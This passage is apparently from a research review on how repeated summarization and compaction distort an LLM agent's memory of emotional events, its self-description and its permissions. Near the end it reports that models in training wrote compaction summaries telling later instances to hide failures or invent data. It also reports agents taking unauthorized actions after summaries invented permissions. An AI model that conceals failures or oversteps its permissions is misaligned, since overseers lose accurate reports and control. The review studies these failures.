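Predicting where the attractor lies is harder than predicting that it exists. The sweetener texts settled at moderate certainty, but the memory tools in Kwon's test turned tentative remarks into plain facts. A tool that extracts facts about a user is likely to write flat statements, so its default may be far more certain than 4.4 out of 10. Perez and colleagues likewise found that the instruction affected where positivity settled. The attractor also depends on what is usual for the subject, such as the default retry limit in Zahn and Chana's test.

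A direct test would use the design of Study 2. Researchers could write ten versions of one agent's history that differ only in how thoroughly it checked its work, or in how it describes itself, and compact each version repeatedly with a real memory prompt. They would need to do this both with and without adding new events. If the ten summaries became indistinguishable, the agent's memory would contain the model's default account of a typical agent.

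## Whether emotional and striking content is amplified or muted

If repeated rewriting pulls an agent's memory toward an ordinary account, the model might keep a painful or startling event because it stands out, or describe it more calmly each time until it no longer does. Perez and colleagues measured a fall in toxicity, which suggests calming. But in an early experiment with ChatGPT, negative events outlasted positive ones. Both results can be right, because "amplified" has several meanings, including that an event is more likely to be kept and that it is described more intensely.

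### Three meanings of "amplified"

An emotional item can survive more often than other items, take up a larger share of what remains, or become more intensely worded.

Suppose an agent's memory holds 20 notes of equal length, and one says that a customer is "furious and threatening to sue". If a rewrite keeps only that note and four others, the complaint grows from 5% of the memory to 20%. The same rewrite may also change the description to "dissatisfied", so the complaint takes up more of the memory but in much calmer language.

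When a model cuts 20 notes to five and keeps the only complaint, the complaint's share rises from 5% to 20%. That rise doesn't prove that the model prefers emotional notes. If the model kept five notes at random, the complaint would survive a quarter of the time. Its share would be 20% in those cases and zero in the rest, so its average share would still be 5%. Detecting a preference takes many runs, and the user of a single agent sees the outcome of only one.

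When emotional and ordinary notes do survive at different rates, the expected share in a large memory is approximately:

new share = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Here *p* is the share of emotional notes before a rewrite, *a* is the chance that an emotional note survives it, and *b* is the chance that an ordinary note does. Each rewrite multiplies the ratio of emotional to ordinary notes by *a*/*b*, so a small advantage can build up. If emotional notes survive 1.2 times as often as ordinary ones, a 5% share grows to 25% after ten rewrites and 67% after twenty. This assumes that the advantage stays constant and that no new notes arrive.

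A share of notes also differs from a share of words, because a complaint cut from forty words to four is still one note but may make up a smaller share of the memory's text.

### Negative events in an early ChatGPT test

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT material from earlier psychology experiments in which people passed it along a chain. They used the 9 January 2023 version, which they call ChatGPT-3. In each prompt, they asked the model for a shorter summary of the story and told it that it could omit information. They fed each summary back with the same prompt until they had three versions, and ran five chains per experiment. The experiment on threats was set up slightly differently.

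They then counted how many of the original pieces of information remained. The last column shows the coefficients from their statistical model, read as differences in the share retained.

| What the model kept more of | Compared with | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
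| Negative readings of ambiguous events | Other readings | 18 |
| Social information | Nonsocial information | 32 |
| Threats | Other negative and neutral statements | 52 |
| Negative statements that are not threats | Neutral statements | 7 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange details in invented myths | Other details | 8 |

The story about positive and negative events follows a girl flying to Australia. For instance, she sits near a man with a nasty cold and gets moved to business class. She also sees a man taking an old woman's bag, but the story doesn't say whether he is helping her or stealing it. The summaries mostly interpreted such ambiguous details negatively, so they distorted the story as well as favoring some details over others.

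The result for threats is the largest, but it may have little to do with emotion. The text was a consumer report on a product such as a running shoe, with statements meant to help a friend who wanted to buy it. One was that the strap could cause sprained ankles in other activities, and another was that the fabric might smell if not cleaned properly. A warning about injury is especially useful to a buyer. With the threats excluded, negative statements led neutral ones by only 7 points.

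The social story suggests a stronger preference for emotional material. It included a student's affair with a professor as well as ordinary events such as waking up late. In the original experiment, people kept gossip and other social information equally well, but ChatGPT kept more of the gossip. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the model may favor emotive social information, particularly when it is negative. The gossip in this story was mostly negative, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT kept more of it because it was gossip or because it was negative.

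Most of these experiments used a single story, which limits what they show about negative events in general. In a story, the bad events often matter more to the plot than the pleasant ones. Repeating the experiment five times with the same story shows that the model consistently keeps certain events, but not that it keeps them because they are negative.

Most of the change happened in the first summary, and the next two largely repeated it, so the advantage didn't compound as in the calculation above. A working agent may be affected differently, because each new event goes through its own first summary. That could keep the share of negative material in its memory above the share in the history without making it grow forever.

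ChatGPT-3 is now a very old model. Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected later models to show many of the same biases, since developers would have little reason to train most of them away. Their July 2025 conference talk with the same title (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2025) still reported the same experiments, and there seems to be no published replication on a newer model.

### Calmer wording in longer chains

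In Study 5, Ghafouri and Ferrara tested emotional content with the same Gemini model, instruction and 100-step chains as in their other studies. They wrote five versions of a social media post by someone leaving a job after five years, taking a new one and moving to another city. The first was purely factual, and the last used capital letters, exclamation marks and words such as "SHAKING" and "crying". A model judge rated intensity from 1 to 7.

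| Post | Start | Step 100 | Change | Loss as a share of the distance above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low intensity | 2.30 | 1.06 | −1.24 | 95% |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 | −1.33 | 62% |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 | −0.85 | 28% |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 | −3.55 | 88% |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 | −3.10 | 54% |

Every post became calmer, and the two most intense lost the most points. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the model selectively suppresses extreme emotion, but intense posts also had more points to lose. The last column divides each post's loss by the most it could have lost, and by this measure the most intense posts no longer show the largest losses. The flattest post lost nearly all its points above the minimum, while the most extreme lost about half.

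Each intensity level had only one post, so the differences between levels may come from the particular wording. The judge also wasn't fully consistent, giving the high-intensity post an average of 4.1 in an earlier check and 5.05 at the start of the experiment. A drop from 4.1 to 1.50 would still be large, so the calming effect is well supported. The claim that the model penalizes strong emotion more than mild emotion is weaker.

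Average intensity dropped quickly in the first ten steps, then leveled off at a little over 2. Long tasks can involve ten compactions, so this result is more relevant to agents than changes that took 100 steps to develop.

The high-intensity post also changed in tone, falling from 5.89 to a slightly negative 3.01 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is very positive. It had mixed "thrilled" with "terrified", and Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the positive context disappeared, leaving language that reads as distress. If so, the post became both calmer and more negative, which would be consistent with the negative readings in the ChatGPT test. None of the other four posts fell clearly below neutral.

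### Several emotional posts in one text

Ghafouri and Ferrara also combined all five posts into one text, presented as reactions from different people, and ran another 100 chains. The judge rated the calmest and the most intense content in each version. The rating for the most intense content fell from 6.85 to 2.51 and the rating for the calmest fell from 2.31 to 1.22, so the gap between them shrank from 4.54 points to 1.29.

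They describe this as the selective destruction of high-intensity content, but the ratings don't show whether the model dropped the most intense post or kept its author's story and removed the capital letters. Dropping the post would have removed emotional material from the memory, while removing the capitals would have changed only the wording, and the post might even have taken up a larger share of the shorter text. Checking whose reactions remained would distinguish the two.

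The combined text had an average intensity of 2.03, compared with 2.24 for posts sent down the chain alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Competition narrowed the spread but did not clearly make the text calmer overall.

### Which emotions last

In a second set of chains, the five posts described the same career change with different emotions. The judge had to pick the main emotion from five options, and the table shows how often it still picked the original one. The last column covers versions the model rewrote once more for a human reader.

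| Original emotion | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After one rewrite for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

Disgust is the only emotion that fits Ghafouri and Ferrara's claim that the chains muted "morally charged negative emotions" most. The angry post was also a moral complaint, about betrayal and being forced out, but it remained recognizably angry in 94% of chains.

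By step 100, 61% of the disgusted posts had become mainly hopeful and 33% mainly anxious. The original already contained a little hope, since its author was starting a new job. Once the model removed the revulsion, the plan to move was most of what remained. In a working agent's memory, a note that a user left a supplier over its conduct could similarly become a note that the user looks forward to working with a new one.

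The judge had no neutral option, so even a mildly annoyed text would count as angry. The percentages for anger and anxiety therefore don't prove that those posts stayed intense. Separate ratings from 0 to 5 suggest that the three durable emotions did stay strong. The joyful posts still scored 4.59 for joy after 100 steps. Ratings for hope also rose, from 0.02 to 1.51 in the angry posts and from 0.23 to 1.52 in the anxious ones.

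The score for joy is hard to reconcile with the other set of chains, where the most excited post lost nearly half its intensity. Both posts celebrated the same career change, and both sets used the same model and instruction. The scales differ, though, and the excited post mixed happiness with being overwhelmed, which may have made it less stable. Either way, how much the model tones down emotion depends on the text.

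The final rewrite for a human reader changed the anxious posts far more than the previous 100 steps did. More than half of them became hopeful, and their average tone moved from clearly negative to positive. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model equates being helpful to a person with being positive. In the first set of chains, the same step made the posts slightly more intense again, but the model guessed at the added feeling rather than recovering the author's own.

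Agents also write different things for different readers. An agent might note for itself that it is worried about a data migration, then tell the user that the migration is going well. If the program later builds the agent's memory from the messages to the user, the worry could be missing even though no compaction removed it. None of these experiments tested this possibility.

Readers also found the high-intensity post more genuine and more memorable than the version from the end of the chain. They rated the original 6.02 out of 7 for feeling genuine and the final version 4.74. Their agreement that the post would stick with them fell from 3.98 to 2.74.

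### Whether the two studies conflict

| | Acerbi and Stubbersfield | Ghafouri and Ferrara, Study 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ChatGPT-3, January 2023 | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
| Instruction | Summarize and shorten the story | Share the important parts with another AI agent |
| Text | Stories and reports with many separate events | Short personal posts about one career change |
| Rewrites | 3 | 100 |
| Measure | Share of the original information still present | Rated intensity, tone and main emotion |
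| Result | Negative and threatening items survive more often | Wording mostly becomes calmer |

The difference in measurement could explain the conflict by itself, since one study counted what survived and the other rated how it sounded. For example, the summary "Passenger had a cold. Bag stolen." keeps both negative events but uses no emotional words.

The texts also differed in how much a model could leave out. In a story with many events, a model can drop the pleasant ones and keep the bad ones. A post about one career change has little to drop, so the model mostly changes the phrasing. The number of rewrites is less likely to explain the difference between the studies, because most of the change came early in both.

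The newer model's summaries may also be calmer because of how its developers trained it, but no one has given both models the same text. A fair test would be to give a current model the flight story with a real memory prompt, then count the events that remain in the summary and rate their wording.

Other results from the Gemini chains show that a newer model can preserve information about a threat. When a text contained four arguments about a controversial campus speaker, the one about physical safety kept 29% of its key ideas, the highest of the three published figures. It kept just as much when it was the only argument in the text. Readers of the final version rated safety as more important than readers of the original did (4.43 compared with 4.00 out of 5), while ratings for free speech and education barely differed between the two groups.

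But the councilman's warning about cost overruns mostly disappeared from the library article. The warning was a side issue in a story about a new investment, while the risk of violence was one of the main arguments about the speaker. Again, how central a detail is to the story predicts its survival better than how negative it is.

### Importance scores as a selection rule

In many agents, the program scores each event before the model summarizes it, and moves only high-scoring events into long-term memory. If emotional events score higher, they will be overrepresented no matter how calmly the model describes them.

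Designers often borrow from psychology when deciding which memories an agent should favor. *PsychoAgent* (2026) cites research showing that people consolidate emotionally arousing experiences more strongly, and that arousal can strengthen high-priority information while suppressing lesser details. In the simulated town in *Generative Agents*, a model scored the importance of memories from 1 to 10. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), such a score captures something like arousal but ignores whether an event was good or bad, so criticism and praise get equal priority if they are equally recent, relevant and important. The same paper tests a variant called NEVER, which is designed to make negative memories easier to retrieve by giving them higher importance when the agent stores them.

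Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZifaMem*, describe an explicit rule of this kind in a memory system for AI companions. The program moves a session summary into long-term memory if:

importance ≥ 0.5, or the session had an emotional peak

A session can therefore qualify by being emotional, even if its importance score is low. A heated argument about a film would qualify with a score of 0.2, while a calm conversation in which the user mentions a food allergy would not qualify with 0.4.

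Suppose 10% of sessions have an emotional peak and 30% of the others reach the importance threshold. By the share formula, emotional sessions would then make up 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.27), or 27%, of long-term memory. These rates are invented, but any similar rule raises the emotional share unless nearly all the calm sessions qualify too. Emotion can count again at retrieval, because the stored emotional data help determine a memory's "strength", which makes up 30% of the retrieval score.

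Users of a companion may want this. Fang and colleagues, who work for the company behind the system, report that judged emotional intelligence was 11.4% higher with their structured memory than with the full raw history. Because the structured memory replaces the whole history, the comparison doesn't show that the emotional rule caused the gain.

Other memory systems also use emotion to decide what to store or retrieve. *Memory Bear AI Memory Science Engine for Multimodal Affective Intelligence* (2026), which describes its developers' own product, lists emotional salience among the conditions for long-term storage, along with repetition, context and relevance to decisions. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey, describes systems that rank events by emotional salience before storing them, and another that retrieves memories whose emotion resembles that of the query. With that kind of retrieval,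 an angry message could bring back mostly angry memories even if they were a small part of the store, giving the agent a more emotional picture of its history than the full store would.

Many importance scores have little to do with emotion. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) gives recency a weight of 0.25 and "entity salience" a weight of 0.15. Entity salience measures the importance of the people and things mentioned, although the paper compares it to the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), an episode's importance is its task score. An agent using that rule would tend to retrieve its successes, and its most disastrous attempts would rank lowest.

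An agent that chooses what to remember by emotion can lose ordinary facts it needs later. Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, tested this on 479 questions about long chat histories. They kept 30% of the messages in each history, chosen without knowing the question, and checked how much of the evidence needed to answer it remained.

| Rule for choosing what to keep | Evidence retained |
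|---|---|
| Emotional intensity alone | 20% |
| Random choice | 30% |
| Most recent | 37% |
| Closeness to the user's usual topics | 52% |
| Four factors, equally weighted | 66% |
| Four factors, with learned weights | 77% |

Selecting messages by emotion alone did worse than chance, so emotional messages were pushing out the ones that mattered. Yet in the best combination of scores, emotion had the second-largest weight (0.55), behind reliability (0.64), which ranks what the user said above what the model said. Emotion is probably a poor guide across the whole conversation but helps to sort the user's messages once reliability has picked them out. Chen and Cheng used a simple emotion score, based mainly on the words in each message, and tested it on one set of chat histories, so a different score or a coding agent's history could give another result. Du notes that estimating importance without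 knowing what the agent will need is still an open problem.

A selection rule and a calming model could also interact. ZifaMem records an emotional peak separately from the text, so a session can qualify even if its summary is bland. If a program instead rescored each note from its current wording, the first rewrite might calm a note and the next consolidation might drop it for seeming unimportant. Emotional events would then be overrepresented at first and disappear later. This is a prediction from how the rules work, and none of these studies tested it.

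Current tests of emotional memory don't show whether memory systems amplify or mute emotions either. *MemEmo* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five systems extract, update and recall users' emotions, and none scored above 45% overall. The benchmark rates the intensity of each emotion on a three-point scale but measures only the size of an error, so storing strong anger as moderate counts the same as storing moderate anger as strong.

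## What happens to an agent's record of itself

Repeated summarization also rewrites an agent's notes on what it did, what it promised and what it is like. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that repeatedly compacts an agent's description of itself and measures how it changes. The closest studies ask agents about themselves before and after compaction, let agents edit their own character profiles, or change a profile and observe how the agent behaves. Any account of how a record of events might become a description of character is therefore an inference from how rewriting changes other kinds of text.

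### From three tickets to a trait

In an invented example, a support agent has a rule to check the server logs before it answers a ticket. On Monday it handles 40 tickets and breaks the rule on three. Its note for the day reads "Answered 3 of 40 tickets before checking the logs, probably because of a timeout." Over the following weeks, the model rewrites the note four times.

| Rewrite | Text | Omitted | Added | What in the note could still refute "I am hasty" |
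|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Answered 3 of 40 tickets before checking the logs, probably because of a timeout." | | | The other 37 tickets, and a likely outside cause |
| 1 | "Answered 3 tickets before checking the logs because of a timeout." | The total, and "probably" | Certainty about the cause | The timeout |
| 2 | "Answered some tickets before checking the logs." | The number and the timeout | Nothing | Only the hint that this happened on particular tickets, which someone could look up |
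| 3 | "I tend to answer tickets before checking the logs." | That these were past events | A habit | No fact, but it names a behavior that someone could count |
| 4 | "I am hasty." | The tickets and the logs | A trait that covers all the agent's work | Nothing |

The first rewrite makes the agent look better because it turns a probable excuse into a definite one. The note starts to count against the agent only when the second rewrite drops the excuse. That version is literally true, but the next rewrite could use it to suggest that the agent does this often.

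If "hasty" means answering first at least half the time, the original note is good evidence against the final one. An agent like that would answer first on three or fewer of 40 tickets about once in 100 million days, assuming the tickets are independent. But if "hasty" describes any agent that ever breaks the rule, Monday's record supports the final note. The agent can't tell from the final note which meaning applies, so it doesn't know how seriously to take the note.

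The first two rewrites resemble the changes that retelling chains make to numbers and hedges. The third turns an event into a habit, as the models in Liang and colleagues' test often did with a user's request. But an agent that only compacts its history might never reach the fourth version. The summary request used by Codex, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints, covers progress, decisions, constraints, user preferences, remaining steps and critical data, but not the agent's character. A closed ticket might drop out of the summary. Reflection and consolidation are more likely to produce a trait because they are meant to produce general conclusions. Still, a model can add one unprompted, as the model in Navid's Python demonstration did.

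### Why a trait outlasts the events behind it

The trait "I am hasty" takes three words, compared with fourteen for the original note, so cutting it saves little space. The trait also seems useful for longer, since a warning about haste could apply to any task, while Monday's tickets matter little by the next month.

A trait in an agent's record doesn't go out of date in any obvious way. If the record counts how often the agent answered too early, consolidation can replace the old count with a newer one. But a trait such as "I am hasty" has no date or number, so a new count doesn't clearly supersede it.

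Later events also tend to confirm the line, which can survive whether or not the agent improves. Suppose the agent keeps answering first on 7.5% of tickets, as it did on Monday. The chance that it does so at least once in the next 40 tickets is 1 − 0.925⁴⁰, or about 96%. If the agent records only the exceptions, its notes will probably contain a new example of haste and no mention of the 37 or so tickets it handled properly. If the agent stops answering first, the model may treat this as evidence that the warning is working and keep it.

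Some designs also store identity and events in different places. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) presents soul.py, open-source software that keeps an agent's personality, values, limits and communication style in one file, SOUL.md, and a log of its interactions in another, MEMORY.md. A program eventually has to shorten the log, but the identity file can stay as it is. If an agent may edit its identity file and copies "I am hasty" into it, that line can remain after the evidence for it has been cut from the log. People can read and correct both files, but they would have to notice the line and know that Monday's record didn't justify it.

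### Caricature or generic assistant

Existing findings support two opposed predictions about where a self-description ends up after many rewrites.

An agent's record of itself might become a caricature based on a few striking events. Suppose that in a month the support agent handles 900 tickets, upsets one customer and finds a billing bug that everyone else had missed. Its stored description might read "Hasty and bad with angry customers, but brilliant under pressure." Each claim is based on some event, but the description omits the hundreds of ordinary tickets. This prediction fits the early ChatGPT result in which negative events were preserved best, and importance scores that favor unusual events would have a similar effect.

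Or the description might gradually become one that any assistant could give, such as "I handle tickets carefully, communicate clearly and learn from my mistakes," with no mention of the bug or the angry customer. This prediction fits the chains in which texts that started out different converged on the model's usual way of writing. Such a failure is probably the harder one to notice, since few users would object to a sentence like that.

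A matching test could distinguish caricatures from generic descriptions. Researchers could take several agents with different histories and ask a reader to match each stored description to its history. The reader could easily match caricatures, even though they misstate how often things happened, but could only guess with generic descriptions. A real memory might also combine the two, for example with a stock sentence followed by one vivid incident, or start as a caricature and become generic later.

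### Answers about identity after compaction

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how compaction affects the way an agent presents itself. They collected 57 long working sessions, mostly in software, from people using Claude Code and Codex. The sessions contained 169 compactions. At various points, they copied the agent's context, asked the copy a question, such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

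A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a default assistant, which typically disclaims having preferences. After the filler, a model tended to give that cautious answer. After real coding work, it was more likely to name Python and defend the choice. On one representative session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower with the real history than with the filler. In a detailed analysis of that session, the gap averaged 0.72 points over 12 positions, and five compactions did not close it. Across the study, compaction neither reliably reset the shift nor made it larger.

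This counts against a simple version of the fading prediction, because the agents moved away from the default manner and compaction didn't bring them back. It isn't evidence of caricature either. When Ding and colleagues substituted text from an unrelated session, the answers shifted by a comparable amount, so the agent's own history wasn't necessary. The shift was also often present at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily afterwards. They scored answers to questions, so their results don't show whether the summaries themselves contained anything about the agent's preferences or character.

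A different failure gives some support to fading. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as somebody else and claimed it couldn't message its user. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to the program that ran the agent, which put Paul's persona in the system prompt only on the first turn of a session. On later turns, the agent still had the full conversation, including the parts in which it had spoken as Paul.

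In a reconstruction, the agent received one or more automated check-ins and then a human message. It failed in some way in 37 of 40 sessions where the persona was missing from later turns, and in none of the 20 where the program supplied it on every turn. The conversation history could sometimes make up for the missing prompt. No agent lost the persona in 20 sessions where the check-ins came right after a conversation rich in personal detail. But when Fraile Navarro asked agents that seemed to have recovered "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, and most of the rest called themselves Claude. All 17 agents whose system prompt still had the persona answered as Paul.

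The model had ample text showing that it had been Paul but didn't treat that text as a description of itself. Part of the Claude Code system prompt remained, so the agents may have been following it instead of falling back on their training. The experiment used one model and involved no compaction, but it suggests that an agent could have "I am hasty" in its notes without taking it as a fact about itself. Codex may make this more likely by introducing each summary as the work of "another language model", though no one seems to have tested whether that wording matters.

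### Agents that edit their own profiles

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents' stored self-descriptions over time, but the agents changed them through reflection, not compaction. The study placed 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simulated desert with too little water, where an agent died if its supply reached zero. Each agent had an assigned character. One was a teacher looking for her scattered pupils, another was a trader who charged as much for water as frightened buyers would pay, and seven were ruthless.

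The program stored two profiles for each character, an original that never changed and a current one that the agent could edit. Both listed values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and the agent saw both on every turn. The agent also wrote its own memories and scored each from 1 to 10 for importance. When the scores of new memories reached a set total, the model received the two profiles and a selection of its most important memories, and decided whether to revise the current profile. The prompt included an instruction to revise it "ONLY if these experiences have genuinely changed you" and a note that most reflections change nothing.

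The first experiment had nine runs of up to 300 turns, with three levels of water cost. The agents added 111 moral boundaries across these runs. Ng and colleagues sorted them by theme afterwards, and the largest group, 27 (24%), concerned self-deception. Sela, the teacher, added "I will not lie to myself about why I am afraid", and Drusa, a cult leader, added "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power".

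The prompts give the model an old and a new version of itself, along with the question of whether experience has changed it. This encourages a story about growing self-knowledge, though the prompts never mention self-deception.

These boundaries are relevant to both predictions. A kindly teacher and a manipulative cult leader arrived at the same concern, as we would expect if the model has a habitual way of describing moral growth. But each boundary suits its character, and a reader could easily tell which one was Drusa's. The scoring guide is also biased toward caricature. It gives an empty cell a 1 and reserves the top scores for events such as witnessing a death or betraying a central value, so an agent's uneventful turns have little influence when it reconsiders who it is.

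A separate experiment varied the threshold, with one 40-turn run at each setting. The last column gives the net change in boundaries that protect other people.

| Importance needed to trigger reflection | Agents that revised their profile, out of 25 | Average turn of first revision | Change among the ruthless characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | +2 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | +2 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 0 |

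A low threshold gives agents more chances to revise their self-descriptions, so they are almost bound to do so earlier and more often. In practice, how much an agent's self-description changes depends partly on how often its program prompts it to reconsider, whatever has happened to it. Only 8 of the 75 agent histories included a revision, so the table provides very little evidence about whether the threshold affects the direction of change.

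The number of boundaries the ruthless characters gained overstates how much more moral they became. In one run with the lowest water cost, they had a net gain of nine boundaries. After Ng and colleagues merged close paraphrases and classified the rest, the net gain in boundaries protecting others was one. One character, Mire, started with no boundaries and added five, but four were about itself or had no moral content. These counts are provisional because the classification relied on keywords and one person's corrections.

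A ruthless character that acquires scruples could be drifting toward the model's trained helpfulness, or responding to the harsh setting or to the display of two profiles. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they had no condition without assigned characters. Some agents also died too early to observe. Hale, the water trader, died before its first reflection in six of nine runs. In another run, it revised its profile five times without completing a trade and ended up describing itself as "capable of self-deception".

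Compaction pushes a model to shorten its record of itself. *MICROVERSE*, by contrast, always kept the original profile in view, and no group of characters had a net loss of boundaries in the runs for which Ng and colleagues give a breakdown. The experiment therefore shows what a model adds to a self-description when invited to revise it, but not what it would remove to save space.

### Restoring the old description

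If a program keeps the original profile, a bad revision is easy to undo, but its effect on behavior may not be. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty, then replaced it with one that called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. Under the new description, the agent had repeated exchanges that rewarded speed and confidence, and it could store memories of them. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

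The test had five tasks, such as deciding whether to roll out a security patch on incomplete data. A judge model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style and how well they matched the description in use at the time.

| Condition | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| New description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
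| New description with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the shift that remained after the restoration was:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The last condition amounts to the original description plus those memories, so 0.68 measures how strongly the memories counteracted the description. Tallam interprets this as the earlier identity persisting through memory. But the memories were of users who wanted fast, confident answers, so the agent may just have been following what it took to be its users' wishes, which is much of what memory is for. The experiment didn't include a condition in which the agent had the same exchanges under its original description, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. It also used one model, five handwritten tasks and one judge, so the figure could be quite different for another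 agent.

In a second pilot, Tallam used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks and measured automatically how far each answer was from the agent's original one. The memories this time were 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Restoring the description reduced the answers' distance in meaning from the originals by only about 20%.

This result may not be confirmation, because the memories may have had nothing to do with identity. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at the start and 575 after the restoration, perhaps because the model was imitating the short answers in its memory. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate leftover effects of the old description from the effect of putting any extra text in the context.

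Someone trying to correct an agent may achieve little by deleting "I am hasty" from its profile if its memory still contains a dozen examples of quick answers.

### When changed text does not change conduct

An agent's self-description can also change while its behavior stays the same, because its behavior depends on the model's training, the system prompt, the user's request and the rest of the notes as well. The support agent could store "I am hasty" and still check the logs every time because its system prompt requires it. *MICROVERSE* deliberately left agents free to violate their stated boundaries, and Ng and colleagues didn't test whether the new boundaries affected what the agents did.

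Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether summarizing distorts an agent's record of what it may do. Chu had small open-weight models work through tasks with a fixed list of permissions, summarized their histories, and looked for sentences in the summaries that contradicted the list. In new test cases, 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% by gpt-oss-20b contained an invented restriction. Invented permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates are probably higher, because a simple program flagged suspect summaries first and AI models checked only those.

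Chu then restarted each task from the moment of compaction, running the agent four times with the original summary and four times with a copy in which neutral filler replaced the false sentence. Replacing invented restrictions made little difference. The agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the restriction and 119 of 148 without it (p = 0.58). A later test on new cases found an effect, but Chu calls it fragile. Replacing false permissions made more difference, with unauthorized actions falling from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. Chu decided on that pooled comparison after seeing the data, and a later set of cases showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48.

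Removing a false line from a summary can fail to change what the agent does. In one case, an agent's summary included the false statement that it needed explicit approval to publish release notes. The agent asked for confirmation in all four runs with that sentence and in all four without it. It stopped asking only when Chu replaced the sentence with one that stated its permission correctly. One of the agent's earlier requests had been rejected for naming the wrong target, and other parts of the summary may still have implied that it should ask.

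Traits recorded in memory can also affect an agent's behavior in tasks unrelated to the events that produced them. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories that expressed preferences such as impatience or thrift, then set tasks where those preferences didn't apply. In all eight models, the memories led agents to choose worse settings for their tools. The rate of degraded settings was 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories, though Dabas and colleagues had refined their scenarios to provoke the problem. The memories were for personalizing an agent, so they presumably described the user rather than the agent. An agent that reads "I am hasty" about itself might act faster to stay in character, or it might take the line as a warning and slow down.

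### Checking a self-description against events

A self-description that changes can still be accurate, because the agent's behavior may have changed too. If the support agent answers 3 of 40 tickets too early in March and 30 of 40 in May, a new line saying that it often skips the logs is correct. Checking for distortion therefore requires comparing the new description with what the agent actually did, not just with the old description.

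Lam and colleagues propose measuring drift as the distance between the current memory and a trusted record of the facts, after converting both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Using the facts as the reference is sensible, but embeddings can miss important differences. "I check the logs first" and "I answer first" describe different behavior, but their embeddings could be close together because they concern the same topic.

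Asking directly whether the events support a sentence works better, but it has limits. In the ticket example, the third rewrite fails because three early answers out of 40 don't amount to a tendency. The second rewrite passes, although it leaves out nearly everything that would make the agent look careful. The check catches unsupported additions but not omissions, which someone has to look for separately. The fourth rewrite can't be judged until someone decides what counts as hasty.

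Some of an agent's statements about itself can't be checked against a log of its actions. *MICROVERSE* logged every action, so a researcher could test whether Hale was searching for water or only appearing to, a pattern the agent called "search-theater". But the researcher couldn't establish from the log that Hale was deceiving itself. A boundary that begins "I will not" is a resolution, so past events can't make it true or false, though they might show that a confession it implies is false. Ng and colleagues plan to compare agents' memories with the action log but have not yet reported doing so.

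The record used for checking also has to be independent of the agent's own account. Chu cites an OpenAI report on models in training that sometimes wrote compaction summaries instructing the next instance to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of summaries from one model and 0.27% from another, and reported that better grading lowered the rate in later runs. An agent that followed such an instruction would produce notes that are consistent with each other but misstate what happened.

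An agent can sometimes check its own record. One of the agents that Cloos and colleagues left on a simulated island had celebrated a "50-cycle juggling marathon". It later found that the cycles had been too short for real throws and catches, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. It could do this because it knew how long the cycles had taken. It would have had nothing to check if its memory had contained only "I am a skilled juggler".

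## How to limit the distortion

Most remedies for distorted memory are meant to preserve the kind of evidence that let the island agent correct itself. They keep part of the history where a model can't rewrite it, or require consulting the history before relying on a summary.

### Keeping the originals within reach

Reversible memory keeps the full records on disk and gives the model a shortened version with a way to fetch the rest, so omitted details can be recovered. When Colaco and Lahjouji archived the original text, recall stayed near 0.95 no matter how often the program compacted. But in that test someone asked for each value and the program then fetched the right passage, so the agent never had to notice that anything was missing. An agent doing real work has to notice this itself, and a summary that reads "backup finished" gives it no reason to open the log and find that nobody tested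 the restore.

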